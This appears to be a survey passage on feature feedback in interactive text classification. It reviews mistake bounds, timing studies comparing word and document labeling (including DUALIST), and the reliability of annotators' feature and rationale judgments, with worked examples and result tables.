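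If exceptions continue at a steady rate, so do the program's mistakes. With ten groups and 2 percent exceptions, Sabato's simple method guarantees a long-run mistake rate of at most 20 percent. Sabato also describes a method whose mistake rate approaches 2 percent, but no one knows how to run it efficiently.

Dasgupta and Sabato also assume that the annotator always names the same feature for the same two groups. People can easily break this rule, for example by naming fins one day and gills the next to separate fish from mammals. Splitting the groups further can make the theory apply to these annotators, but going from 10 groups to 20 raises the original bound from 100 mistakes to 400.

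Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, dropped the assumption about groups and allowed any set of possible annotators. In one of their examples, each case is an infinite list of zeros and ones, and its class is the entry at a fixed unknown position. With labels alone, an opponent who picks the cases can force a mistake in every round. With feature feedback, the program makes only one mistake, because the feature the annotator names is the unknown position.

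Annotator errors can also lead to many more mistakes with feature feedback than with labels. Let d be the smallest number of mistakes a program can guarantee with a perfect annotator. With k exceptions, it can always limit its mistakes to (k + 1)d + k by starting over whenever it has made more than d. Bar Oz and colleagues proved that for some problems no method can do much better. With d = 10 and 100 exceptions, the limit is 1,110 mistakes, and in the hardest problems any method can be forced to make at least 908. For label-only problems with the same d, the best bound is 100 plus a constant multiple of about 42.

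The difference arises because the program may justify its predictions with an earlier case that the annotator had mislabeled. The features it gets in reply are then useless, and in the hardest problems it can't detect this until it has made d mistakes with that case. Other problems are much easier, and Bar Oz and colleagues leave open which properties make a problem easier or harder.

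## What labeling words gained over labeling documents

Researchers originally asked annotators about words to save them time, although the guarantees for feature feedback are stated in terms of mistakes or labels. Four studies between 2006 and 2011 timed people labeling words and documents, and in all four, people judged words faster. The total time saved is harder to establish because it also depends on how much a classifier learns from each answer.

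### Seconds per judgment

| Year | Annotators | Seconds per word | Seconds per document | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2006 | 8 | 2.8 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
| 2008 | 3 | not published | not published | 3.7 |
| 2011 | 5 | 3.2 | 10.8 | 3.4 |

The 2006 figures come from Raghavan and colleagues, who showed participants one item at a time. Across the five tasks, participants took an average of 2.4 to 3.6 seconds per word and 12.6 to 19.8 seconds per document. Longer documents took only slightly longer (the correlation was 0.29), probably because participants were told to read only as much as they needed. Participants found words harder to judge than documents, rating their ease at 3.8 and 4.2 out of 5 respectively, and those who knew little about a subject found the words very hard.

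In DUALIST, the 2011 tool, typing in a new word took 5.9 seconds. Discarding an ambiguous document took 9.9 seconds, almost as long as labeling one, since the annotator has to read it first.

The table leaves out the 2009 study because its annotators marked fields inside texts, which takes much longer than choosing one class for a document. At the speeds given earlier, labeling a whole apartment advertisement takes about 80 seconds, 20 times as long as labeling a single word. Labeling words therefore has a much larger speed advantage on tasks of this type.

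### How much a perfect choice of words could help

Before testing people's judgments, Raghavan and colleagues estimated the most that feature feedback could achieve. They kept only the oracle's top-ranked words, trying many cutoffs and using the best one for each of the 42 tasks. The table shows the average F1 after 7 and 22 labeled documents chosen by uncertainty sampling. The last column shows the average F1 with 1,000 randomly chosen documents and the full vocabulary.

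| Tasks | 7 documents, all words | 7 documents, oracle's words | 22 documents, all words | 22 documents, oracle's words | 1,000 documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reuters news (10) | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Newsgroups (20) | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| News events (10) | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Baseball/hockey | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
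| Autos/motorcycles | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

These gains are overstated. The full vocabulary was one of the cutoffs, so the best cutoff could never score below it, and the best of many scores is usually raised somewhat by chance. Still, most of the differences are too large to be explained by chance alone.

A smaller vocabulary might help the classifier learn better weights from the same documents, or help it choose more useful documents to ask about. To separate these effects, Raghavan and colleagues ran the experiment in two orders. In one, the oracle cut the vocabulary at the start, so the classifier with the smaller vocabulary also chose the documents. In the other, a classifier with the full vocabulary chose all the documents, and the oracle cut the vocabulary only for the final training. The results were almost the same. Cutting at the start was slightly better after 22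 documents, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Nearly all of the gain therefore came from learning a better model, rather than from choosing better documents to label. With seven labeled documents, thousands of words separate the classes by coincidence. Choosing seven different documents would replace these coincidences with new ones, whereas cutting the vocabulary removes most of them. This suggests that someone who has already labeled some documents could still benefit from marking the important words.

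With 1,000 documents, the full vocabulary did better than the short one. In 1,000 posts, half from each class, a neutral word such as "Tuesday" that occurs in three posts out of ten would occur in about 300, and almost always between 130 and 170 of those would be about hockey. The classifier can therefore learn from the labels alone that the word is useless. A short vocabulary also omits many words that provide weak but real evidence, and the classifier has no evidence when a post contains none of the words that were kept. The best vocabulary was already growing between 7 and 22 documents, from an average of 48 features to 487 on the newsgroups.

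### Replaying people's judgments

Raghavan and colleagues next replaced the oracle with the word judgments they had recorded from their participants. In each round of the simulation, the program got the true label of one document and looked up a participant's judgments of ten words. If the participant had marked a word as relevant, the program multiplied that word's counts by 10. Replaying judgments instead of questioning participants live let the researchers repeat each run many times. Words that the participant had never seen counted as unmarked, which probably made the feedback look less useful than it would be in practice.

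Besides F1, they measured *efficiency*, which summarizes the learning curve up to 42 documents:

efficiency = 1 − Σ(F₁₀₀₀ − Fₜ) / Σ(F₁₀₀₀ − Rₜ)

Fₜ is the system's F1 after t documents, Rₜ is the F1 after t randomly chosen documents, and F₁₀₀₀ is the F1 after 1,000 random documents. The sums run over t = 2, 7, 12 and so on up to 42. If F₁₀₀₀ is 0.9, Rₜ averages 0.5 and Fₜ averages 0.6, the efficiency is 1 − 0.3/0.4, or 0.25. An efficiency of zero means the system learns no faster than it would from random documents.

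In the table, the first number in each cell is for documents alone and the second is for documents with word judgments.

| Task | F1, 7 documents | F1, 22 documents | Efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseball/hockey | 0.49 → 0.60 | 0.63 → 0.70 | 0.29 → 0.54 |
| Company earnings | 0.61 → 0.73 | 0.80 → 0.86 | 0.10 → 0.36 |
| Autos/motorcycles | 0.35 → 0.60 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.18 → 0.40 |
| Hurricane Mitch | 0.04 → 0.60 | 0.08 → 0.58 | 0.11 → 0.62 |
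| Middle East politics | 0.14 → 0.29 | 0.32 → 0.49 | 0.51 → 0.72 |
| Ten news events (average) | 0.09 → 0.24 | 0.18 → 0.22 | 0.14 → 0.11 |

Hurricane Mitch has by far the largest gain. Stories about it are presumably rare in a collection of 67,111 documents, so a classifier that starts with one example has trouble finding more, while labeling the word "Mitch" lets it find them immediately. Even the word judgments of the participant who confused earnings with acquisitions raised the efficiency on earnings stories from 0.10 to 0.29.

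For the ten news events in the last row, Raghavan and colleagues treated every word in the official topic descriptions as relevant, including the names of people and places, instead of using the participants' judgments. Adding these words raised F1 after both 7 and 22 documents but lowered efficiency, so labeling documents alone probably did better toward the end, between 27 and 42 documents. The descriptions were not written to separate one topic from another, and giving extra weight to all their words may have hurt the classifier's performance once it had more labels.

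The table compares runs with the same number of documents, which is not the same as equal annotation time. Each session started with two labeled documents, so reaching seven took five rounds and up to 50 word judgments. At the measured speeds, the documents take 100 seconds and the words another 141. In that time, an annotator could label about 17 documents. Drawing a straight line between the scores for 7 and 22 documents gives a rough estimate of what 17 documents alone would achieve:

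| Task | 7 documents and up to 50 words | About 17 documents (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseball/hockey | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Company earnings | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Autos/motorcycles | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Hurricane Mitch | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Middle East politics | 0.29 | 0.26 |

By this estimate, the word judgments saved a great deal of time on Hurricane Mitch and little or none on the other four tasks. The baseline is also uncertain. With seven baseball and hockey documents and no word judgments, F1 was 0.59 in the oracle experiment but 0.49 here, although the setup appears to be the same. That difference is almost as large as the gain from the word judgments.

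A better schedule for asking about words could improve the result, because most of the benefit came from the first few questions. On autos and motorcycles, the program presented "car" in the first round in 70 percent of the runs, and "bike" within five rounds in 80 percent. On Hurricane Mitch, asking about words for more than ten rounds added little. Raghavan and colleagues also expected that labeling words in a list would take less time than labeling them one by one.

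### One minute of words against ten minutes of documents

In 2008, Druck and colleagues compared labeling words with labeling documents by elapsed time. Three annotators each worked on three classification tasks: IBM versus Mac computers, medicine versus space, and baseball versus hockey. For each task, they judged 100 words and then 100 documents, and could discard any item. Because the words came first, any benefit from practice went to document labeling. The words came from a fixed list made by clustering the unlabeled documents, while uncertainty sampling chose the documents. The program trained on the words with generalized expectation (GE) criteria, and on the documents with *entropy regularization*, a method that also rewards confident predictions on unlabeled documents.

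On IBM and Mac, one minute of labeling words gave 80 percent accuracy, while ten minutes of labeling documents gave 77 percent. One annotator's classifier was more accurate after 30 seconds of labeling words than after 12 minutes of labeling documents. Another annotator's classifier reached 90 percent accuracy on baseball and hockey after 90 seconds of labeling words, when the document-based classifier was still at about 50 percent.

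These are the most striking cases. Averaged over all nine sessions, final accuracy was only 1.0 percent higher with words, so the main benefit was faster labeling. The classifier learned about as much from a hundred labeled words as from a hundred labeled documents, and labeling the words took a little over a quarter of the time.

The document-based classifier's accuracy also fluctuated between consecutive 30-second intervals, so a comparison at one moment could easily coincide with a low point. The annotators discarded many of the documents, which took time but produced no training data. Because the training methods differed, the experiment can't show how much of the advantage came from labeling words and how much from GE.

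Druck and colleagues also estimated the speed-up on nine tasks with an oracle labeling the words. They increased the number of labeled documents until the document-based classifier was no longer significantly worse than GE, then used the 2006 finding that a document takes five times as long as a word:

speed-up = 5 × documents needed / words shown

On baseball and hockey, it took 200 labeled documents to match 50 labeled words chosen by an oracle, and the speed-up from labeling words was 20. When the 50 words came from the clustering, 40 labeled documents were enough to match them, and the speed-up fell to 4.

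| Task | Speed-up, oracle-chosen words | Speed-up, automatically proposed words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseball/hockey | 20 | 4 |
| Movie reviews | 15 | 2 |
| IBM/Mac | 11 | 5 |
| Medicine/space | 9 | 4 |
| Real and model cars and aircraft | 8 | 4 |
| Twenty newsgroups | 6.5 | 3 |
| Financial/healthcare web pages | 5 | 5 |
| Web pages by industry | 4 | 1.7 |
| University web pages | 3.5 | 1 |

The second column is closer to the speed-up a real project could get. The speed-up shrinks by the largest factor for movie reviews, where clustering yielded very few usable words.

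Both columns depend on the ratio of five to one. With Druck and colleagues' own measured ratio of 3.7, the range for automatically proposed words becomes 0.7 to 3.7, and labeling words is slower than labeling documents on the university web pages. They considered their estimates conservative because discarding a word should be faster than labeling it, but the 2006 average already included words that participants had marked as irrelevant or unknown, so this correction is probably small. A better reason to consider the estimates conservative is that a difference can stop being statistically significant before the document-based classifier has fully caught up.

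### Live sessions with a responsive system

The 2008 study used a fixed list of words, but in the 2009 study by Druck and colleagues, the program chose new words after each round of answers. Three annotators marked fields, one in apartment advertisements and two in references from research papers. Each spent five two-minute rounds labeling whole texts, five labeling words one at a time and five labeling words in a grid.

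All three annotators trained more accurate models by labeling words than by labeling documents. The grid was slightly worse than single words for the first annotator and better for the other two. If the annotators worked in the order in which the paper lists the conditions, they had practiced on documents before labeling words, which would favor word labeling.

In one session, labeling 19 features, such as "call" for the contact field and "deposit" for the rent field, raised accuracy on the apartment advertisements from 46.5 to 67.1 percent. Ordinary training needed 22 fully labeled advertisements to reach 66.1 percent. At the speeds measured in the same study, labeling 19 features takes about a minute and a quarter, while labeling 22 advertisements takes half an hour. The estimate for features leaves out time spent on any words the annotator skipped and on the earlier labels that had brought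 the model to 46.5 percent.

But whether they labeled words or whole documents, the annotators spent more time waiting for the program to retrain than labeling. DUALIST removed most of this delay.

For his 2011 study, Settles recruited five members of his research group to label university web pages, science newsgroups and movie reviews. On each collection, every annotator used each of three versions of DUALIST for six minutes. One version had them label both words and documents, one only documents chosen by uncertainty sampling, and one only random documents. The annotators had a minute or two to try the tool and could not see how accurate their classifiers were.

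The full version learned faster than the document-only versions in 13 of the 15 comparisons and was no worse in the other two. It often reached at least 90 percent of the accuracy of a classifier trained on all the labels.

In one of these, on movie reviews, the annotator labeled only four words. He typed all four himself and answered none of the program's questions about words, so the session was close to ordinary document labeling.

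An annotator using DUALIST to classify university web pages found course words the easiest to recognize, and 71 percent of his word labels were for the "course" class. Some were doubtful, such as "instructor", which also appears on faculty pages. With a long list of course words, almost any page is likely to contain one, and DUALIST's pass over the unlabeled pages then links the other words on those pages to courses. The classifier ended up assigning too many pages to that class.

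At 3.2 seconds per word, the annotators could label at most 56 words in the three minutes before they shifted toward documents. Settles thought that DUALIST was running out of obvious words by then, which fits the 2006 finding that most of the useful words came up within the first ten rounds. If he is right, labeling words can replace the slow early part of document labeling, when the classifier has seen very few examples, but it can't replace document labeling entirely.

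Word labeling may also have made the documents faster to judge. Labeling a document took 9.7 seconds in the full version, 10.0 when the program asked only about uncertain documents, and 12.3 with random documents. Annotators using the full version may have been faster because they did most of their document labeling late in the session, when they were more familiar with the topic.

Settles also tested DUALIST on other tasks. One person spent ten minutes on each of the words "hard", "line" and "serve", training a classifier to tell apart the word's senses by labeling an average of 76 sentences and 32 words or phrases. Accuracy was between 78 and 83 percent, which Settles considered comparable to systems trained on thousands of labeled sentences. Another ten-minute session produced a filter for English-language tweets with an estimated accuracy of 85 percent. Neither test included a ten-minute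 session of labeling only sentences or tweets, so the results show that the tool is practical but not how much the labeled words contributed.

### A larger test with ordinary internet users

None of these studies had more than eight annotators. The annotators in 2006 were six graduate students and two employees of an information technology company, and those in 2011 were all computer science researchers. The 2008 and 2009 papers don't describe theirs. Many of the topics were also easy, because most people know some words about hockey or space. Only the oracle experiments covered a wide range of tasks.

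Settles and Zhu suspected that the first five DUALIST annotators had benefited from knowing how such algorithms work. So in *Behavioral Factors in Interactive Training of Text Classifiers*, they repeated the experiment with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. After they removed spammers and people with technical problems, 171 workers remained. Each used only one version of the tool on one collection, for six minutes on the science newsgroups or ten minutes on movie reviews.

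The result held on one of the two collections, the science newsgroups, where workers who could label words had significantly better classifiers after about four minutes and at the end. On movie reviews, the final accuracies did not differ significantly, and workers with the full version seemed to lag behind those who labeled only uncertain documents. However, the best quarter of the full-version users on movie reviews did much better than the best quarter in either document-only group.

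Settles and Zhu looked for what the successful workers did differently. Many never typed a word of their own, while a few typed dozens:

| Words typed in | Workers, science newsgroups | Workers, movie reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many (24–42 or 21–62) | 5 | 8 |
| Some (2–19 or 1–15) | 9 | 13 |
| None | 9 | 11 |

On both collections, the workers who typed no words trained the weakest classifiers. Those who typed many words did better than the average worker in either document-only group, especially on movie reviews. In a regression on the movie-review sessions, each typed word was associated with 0.2 points more accuracy, so 40 words would correspond to 8 points. Answering the program's questions about words or documents had no measurable effect. On the science newsgroups, the number of typed words didn't matter in the regression, but spreading the labels evenly over the four classes seemed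 to help. This agrees with the 2011 session in which too many course words made the classifier worse.

The workers chose how many words to type, so the regression can't show that typing words caused the improvement. People who know a lot about films may type more words and also make better decisions in other parts of the task. The groups were also small, and the regressions explained less than half of the variation in accuracy. An experiment could settle the question by asking randomly chosen workers to type words.

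*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) reports a related timed comparison, though not a replication. Thirty-seven people without programming experience built filters for unwanted YouTube comments, spending up to 15 minutes on each of three methods: labeling examples, writing keyword rules and giving instructions to a language model. The rules classified comments directly instead of training a model. Written instructions generally produced the best filters fastest, but participants found keyword rules easiest for filtering out a specific topic or event. Hurricane Mitch, the topic where labeling words had helped most in 2006, was also a specific event.

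## How reliable people's judgments of features are

People's quick judgments about words save time only if they are good enough to train on. Researchers have tested this by comparing the judgments with an oracle's and by training classifiers on the judgments. The two tests can give different results, because an annotator who disagrees with the oracle about many words may still train a good classifier.

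### Precision, recall and kappa

Suppose Ann and Ben judge which of ten words are relevant to the baseball and hockey task. Five are relevant according to the oracle: "puck", "goalie", "inning", "pitcher" and "Leafs" (from the name of Toronto's hockey team). The other five are "score", "team", "Tuesday", "article" and "banana". Ann marks "puck", "goalie", "inning", "pitcher", "score" and "team". Ben marks only "puck", "goalie", "inning" and "score".

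*Precision* is the share of an annotator's marked words that the oracle also considers relevant. Ann's is 4/6, or 0.67, and Ben's is 3/4, or 0.75. *Recall* is the share of the oracle's relevant words that the annotator marked, which is 0.8 for Ann and 0.6 for Ben. Marking more words usually raises recall and lowers precision, as it does here.

*Kappa* measures how far two annotators agree with each other, so it needs no oracle:

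kappa = (p_o − p_c) / (1 − p_c)

p_o is the share of words on which they gave the same answer, and p_c is the share on which they would agree by chance. Ann and Ben disagree only about "pitcher" and "team", so p_o is 0.8. Ann marked 60 percent of the words and Ben 40 percent. If they had marked words at random at these rates, both would have marked a given word 24 percent of the time and both would have left it unmarked 24 percent of the time, so p_c is 0.48. Kappa is therefore 0.32/0.52, or 0.62. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

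Kappa doesn't measure whether people's judgments are correct. Ann and Ben both missed "Leafs" and both marked "score", and kappa counts each of these shared mistakes as agreement.

### Finding the oracle's twenty best words

In their 2006 user study, Raghavan and colleagues mixed the oracle's top twenty words for each task with words from much further down the ranking, and eight participants judged the words one at a time. The table compares the participants' choices with the top words of a classifier trained on 50 documents.

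| Task | Precision, people | Precision, classifier | Recall, people | Recall, classifier | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseball/hockey | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Autos/motorcycles | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Company earnings | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Middle East politics | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Hurricane Mitch | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
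| Average as published | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.68 |

(The classifier's five recall values actually average 0.36.) Participants had not yet read any documents from the collections, and most felt they knew little about the subjects. On average, they rated their expertise at 2.4 out of 5. They still did better than the classifier on every measure except recall for Hurricane Mitch.

The comparison favors the participants, though, because they chose from a short list that contained all twenty good words, while the classifier presumably had to find them among tens of thousands. The participants' precision also depends on how many weak words were in the list, which the paper does not report. Someone who marked every word in a list of forty would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. The recall figures are easier to interpret and show that participants recognized about two thirds of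 the best words.

The average kappa of 0.68 counts as substantial agreement on a widely used scale. Agreement was highest on Hurricane Mitch, where participants found just over half of the oracle's words, so they must have missed many of the same ones. On baseball and hockey, they found more of the oracle's words but also marked many other words, and they often disagreed about those. Raghavan and colleagues attribute much of the variation between participants to differences in caution.

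Some misses reflect a lack of information. The participant who didn't recognize "ct" as an abbreviation for cents chose the option that included "don't know", which was the right answer given what she knew. Reuters stories usually use "cts", and the software had removed word endings, so she probably saw a form even harder to recognize than the original. Scoring against the oracle doesn't distinguish her answer from a bad judgment about a word she understood.

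The participant who confused earnings with acquisitions shows that good judgment about words doesn't require much knowledge of the subject. She found 14 of the 20 relevant words and marked only five irrelevant ones, for a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.70. Both are above the participants' averages for the earnings task.

### Low precision against a strict oracle

In the 2008 user study by Druck and colleagues, three annotators labeled words and documents for three tasks. Their precision on words averaged 0.62 and their recall 0.96. On documents, precision was 0.95 and recall was 0.72.

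Recall on documents is low mainly because the annotators skipped some of them. Dividing 0.72 by 0.95 suggests that they labeled about three quarters of the documents and discarded the rest. Annotator 2 seems to have discarded about 60 of the 100 documents about IBM and Mac computers. When the annotators did label a document, they were nearly always right.

Precision on words is low partly because the oracle's threshold is high. The threshold is the average score of the 200 most informative words. Suppose this average is 0.02 bits, and "rink" occurs in 30 of 1,000 hockey posts and in none of 1,000 baseball posts. The mutual information of "rink" is then about 0.015 bits, so the oracle rejects it. An annotator who labels "rink" as a hockey word is right about every post that contains it, but the label lowers her precision. Druck and colleagues checked the extra words the annotators had labeled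 and found them moderately relevant.

The results for individual annotators show that strictness is only part of the explanation. The table gives their precision on words.

| Annotator | IBM/Mac | Medicine/space | Baseball/hockey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

All three annotators had their lowest precision on baseball and hockey, as one would expect if the oracle rejected many sensible sports words. But that doesn't explain why annotator 2 had the lowest precision on every task, since the same oracle was used for everyone. Druck and colleagues suspected that this person didn't know the subjects well enough, and suggested letting annotators look through the data before they start. On IBM and Mac, all three agreed on only five words: "hp", "dos", "ibm", "apple" and "mac". For hockey, they agreed on seven, including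 "leafs", "period" and "shots".

Scoring the same labels against several thresholds would show the effect of strictness, but the paper reports only one. Recall was higher than in 2006, but this doesn't show that the annotators were better. In 2006, the oracle picked its twenty words from the whole vocabulary, including obscure ones such as "ct". In 2008, annotators saw a word only if it was prominent in a cluster of the unlabeled documents, and the word then had to pass the oracle's threshold. Words that meet both conditions are usually easy to recognize.

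### Correcting a program that explains itself

The annotators in these studies judged words for a program that had barely started to learn. In daily life, people are more likely to use a classifier that already works, such as an email program that sorts messages into folders, and notice its mistakes. *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems* (Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, 2009) examines how people correct such a program when it explains its predictions.

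They used 122 messages that an employee of the energy company Enron had sorted into four folders, for personal mail, résumés, the company's bankruptcy and company news. A program that learned rules and a naive Bayes classifier predicted the folder of each message. Thirteen students without a background in computer science received the predictions on paper, each with one of three explanations:

- the rule that had decided the folder
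- up to five words that had counted for the folder and up to five that had counted against it
- a similar message from the training data

The students could write or say anything that they thought would improve the predictions.

The students overruled the program on 28 percent of the messages. Judged by the employee's own filing, they were right on 22 percent of all messages and wrong on 6 percent, so about one correction in five was a mistake. On another 22 percent of the messages, both the student and the program disagreed with the employee. Stumpf and colleagues think that some of these cases depended on things only the employee knew, and that others may have been his filing errors. After the corrections, 71 to 72 percent of the messages were in the right folder, whichever explanation the students had seen.

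The students made 331 comments about the programs' reasoning. Just over half were suggestions to add or remove words, and another 12 percent were about how much a word should count. Many of the others would be hard for a word-count classifier to use. One student wanted a message in the news folder because the company's chairman had sent it, and another thought that punctuation errors suggested personal mail. The students also had trouble with the list of words that counted against a folder, and none of them commented on it positively. According to Stumpf and colleagues, the two programs could directly use a little over half of the suggestions, but many of these would need an outside source of common-sense knowledge.

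They then tested whether the comments about words would have improved a naive Bayes classifier. The test used only the personal and news folders, with 50 training messages, 11 messages with student feedback, and 371 test messages. For comparison, they trained the classifier on the students' corrected folders without the comments.

One method turned the comments into constraints. If a student rejected a word, the program deleted it from the vocabulary. If a student proposed a word for a folder, training had to give it a positive weight for that folder and make it more predictive than the ten most predictive words the student had not chosen. Stumpf and colleagues also varied the margins by which the word had to meet these requirements.

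The other method, *user co-training*, used the comments to label more messages. For each unlabeled message and each folder, the program counted how many of the student's words for that folder appeared in the message and multiplied the count by the classifier's probability for that folder. If a message contains three of the student's words for news and one for personal mail, and the classifier gives those folders probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, the scores are 1.2 for news and 0.6 for personal mail. The program then took the ten messages with the largest gap between the scores and added each to the training data under its higher-scoring folder.

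The table shows the percentage of test messages sorted into the right folder, averaged over the individual results that Stumpf and colleagues published. The constraint results use the softest setting, but the other settings gave almost the same averages.

| What the classifier used | Comments on keywords | Comments on similar messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrected folders only | 64 | 64 |
| Folders and constraints | 59 | 61 |
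| Folders and user co-training | 77 | 68 |

With user co-training, comments on keywords improved the classifier for 11 of 13 students. Four classifiers rose from 44 percent to between 71 and 81 percent, while one fell from 65 to 51 percent. The gain from comments on similar messages was not statistically significant.

These gains look less impressive against a simple baseline. Of the 371 test messages, 283 were personal, so a program that put every message in the personal folder would be right 76 percent of the time. The best average in the table is only one percentage point higher. The students' comments therefore improved a poor classifier without clearly making it a good one.

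For three students, the constraints lowered accuracy on keywords to about 30 percent, which means that the classifier put most of the personal messages in the news folder. Stumpf and colleagues found that some constraints had forced the classifier into poor settings. Other comments had little effect because students often proposed words the classifier already relied on, such as "enron" for company news, or too few words to change its decisions.

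Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) developed this kind of exchange further in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning*. Their prototype explains how it made each prediction, and users explain their corrections to it. Compared with a traditional learning system, it raised participants' understanding of the program by 52 percent and let them correct its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. The results suggest that people give more useful corrections when they can see how the program uses them.

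*Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems* (Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues, 2007) describes YourNews, a news recommender that let readers view and edit the profile of interests it used to choose stories. Readers liked this control and trusted the system more, but their edits could make the recommendations worse. This agrees with McCallum and colleagues' earlier warning that changing a trained model by hand can upset a balance the user doesn't see.

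### Letting people choose the words

In *End-User Feature Labeling* (2013), Das, Moore and colleagues recruited 43 people, excluding computer science students and anyone with a background in machine learning. Participants read 24 labeled posts, six each about computers, items for sale, medicine and space. In twelve minutes, they highlighted any text they thought would help a program recognize the topic. They could mark single words, phrases, punctuation or several separate words together.

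Participants labeled an average of 32 features each. About 40 percent of these were new to the program, which used only single words and ignored very common ones. Phrases such as "space shuttle" were somewhat more informative on average than the single words people chose, with an information gain of 0.048 compared with 0.040. Combinations of separate words, such as "cold" with "flu", averaged only 0.011, presumably because few posts contain both.

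The participants' features had an average information gain of 0.035, less than half the oracle's 0.078. Ten people chose "sale", the most informative word overall. For medicine, the oracle's best word was "writes", which nobody chose. Usenet programs usually put "writes" before a quotation from an earlier post, so the word was probably common in groups where people answered each other and rarer in advertisements. Because the word has nothing to do with medicine, a classifier that relied on it could fail on medical text from other sources. The participants were arguably right to leave it out, although the omission counts as a miss under the oracle's scoring.

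Das and colleagues also used ConceptNet, a database of common-sense associations, to measure how closely a word's meaning relates to its topic. The participants' words were more closely related to their topics than the oracle's were (0.31 compared with 0.23). But relatedness explained only 4 percent of the variation in information gain, so a closely related word is not necessarily useful.

To train on these labels, Das and colleagues developed a form of *locally weighted logistic regression*. It trains a new classifier for every post it has to classify, and gives more weight to labeled posts that resemble the new one. Word labels change the measure of resemblance:

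distance = (1 − cosine similarity) · (1 − s + o/(M − 1))

weight = e^(−distance²/k²)

M is the number of classes, and k determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. Each word in the new post has a value that depends on how often it occurs there and how rare it is elsewhere. The variable s is the sum of these values for words that the annotator associated with the labeled post's class, and o is the sum for words associated only with other classes. The program replaces negative distances with zero.

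For example, suppose the annotator tied "orbit" to space and "disk" to computers, and a new post contains both words, with values of 0.3 and 0.1. The post has a cosine similarity of 0.1 to each of three labeled posts, one about space, one about computers and one about medicine. With four classes and k² = 0.5, the labeled posts get weights of 0.42, 0.20 and 0.12. Without the word labels, each would get a weight of 0.20.

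A word label can therefore increase or reduce the influence of labeled posts, but the classifier still learns its word weights from posts with correct classes. This probably limits the damage from a bad word label. A bad label also has no effect on a new post that doesn't contain the word.

Das and colleagues compared three methods on the same four topics. The table shows macro-F1 with 24 labeled posts, with and without ten oracle words per class.

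| Method | Labeled posts only | With oracle words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support vector machine with rescaling and pseudo-documents | 0.635 | 0.749 |
| Locally weighted logistic regression | 0.652 | 0.777 |
| Naive Bayes with imaginary occurrences, as in DUALIST | 0.643 | 0.817 |

The participants' labels helped less than the oracle's, with some scores about ten points lower. All three methods still did significantly better with the participants' labels than without any word labels. When Das and colleagues left out the features that participants had created, the support vector machine's gain was no longer significant. With the participants' labels, naive Bayes was the most accurate method and the support vector machine gained the least.

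Unlabeled documents helped less reliably than word labels. They raised the local method's macro-F1 on the newsgroup posts from 0.777 to 0.900 with oracle words, but lowered naive Bayes's macro-F1 on Reuters news from 0.776 to 0.431. Among the methods that used unlabeled documents, the local method handled the participants' labels best.

The experiment also helps explain the very low scores that Settles reported for generalized expectation criteria. Using the same MALLET software, Das and colleagues obtained a macro-F1 of 0.876 on university web pages with ten oracle words per class, while Settles measured an accuracy of 22.2 percent. The tests are not identical, because Das and colleagues used three of the four classes and tuned the penalty on large weights. Still, an unsuitable setting or a software problem in Settles's runs now seems a more likely cause than a weakness of the method.

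### Disagreement over rationales

Agreement is harder to measure for rationales because most words in a document are not part of one. Suppose two people each mark 40 words in a 500-word review, and 20 of these words are the same. They agree on 460 words, or 92 percent, but 440 of those are words that neither marked. Chance alone would give 85 percent agreement, so kappa is only 0.46.

Two people can also mark different passages without either being wrong. In Zaidan and colleagues' study of movie reviews, the annotator marked eight or nine phrases per review, and any two or three of them might have been enough to justify the label. Someone who marked only those would leave out good evidence without marking anything incorrectly. The classifier in that study kept most of its gain from rationales when only half of the reviews had them, so such omissions may do little harm.

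In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) collected rationales for sentiment and common-sense reasoning tasks from six groups of annotators, balanced by age and ethnicity, and found systematic differences between the groups. They then compared the rationales with the words that 16 language models relied on, and found the closest match for older and white annotators.

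Such differences are a problem for the usual practice of scoring everyone against one reference. If one group supplies the reference rationales, annotators from other groups will look less reliable even when their reasons are sound. Adding annotators from the same group would make the reference more consistent but would not correct this bias.

### Which mistakes do harm

Precision and recall are poor predictors of how much a classifier loses from imperfect judgments. Raghavan and colleagues compared their participants' recorded judgments with those of a perfect annotator, who would mark exactly the oracle's top twenty words. The table shows efficiency, the measure of learning speed from the previous section.

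| Task | Documents only | Participants' words | Perfect words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseball/hockey | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Autos/motorcycles | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Company earnings | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Middle East politics | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Hurricane Mitch | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

On average, the participants' judgments produced about four fifths of the gain that perfect judgments did. The only large loss was on autos and motorcycles, where participants had found the most oracle words. The loss was very small on baseball and hockey, where their precision was lowest. After seven documents about Hurricane Mitch, the participants' words gave a better F1 than the oracle's, 0.60 compared with 0.46, so some of the words counted as false alarms must have been useful.

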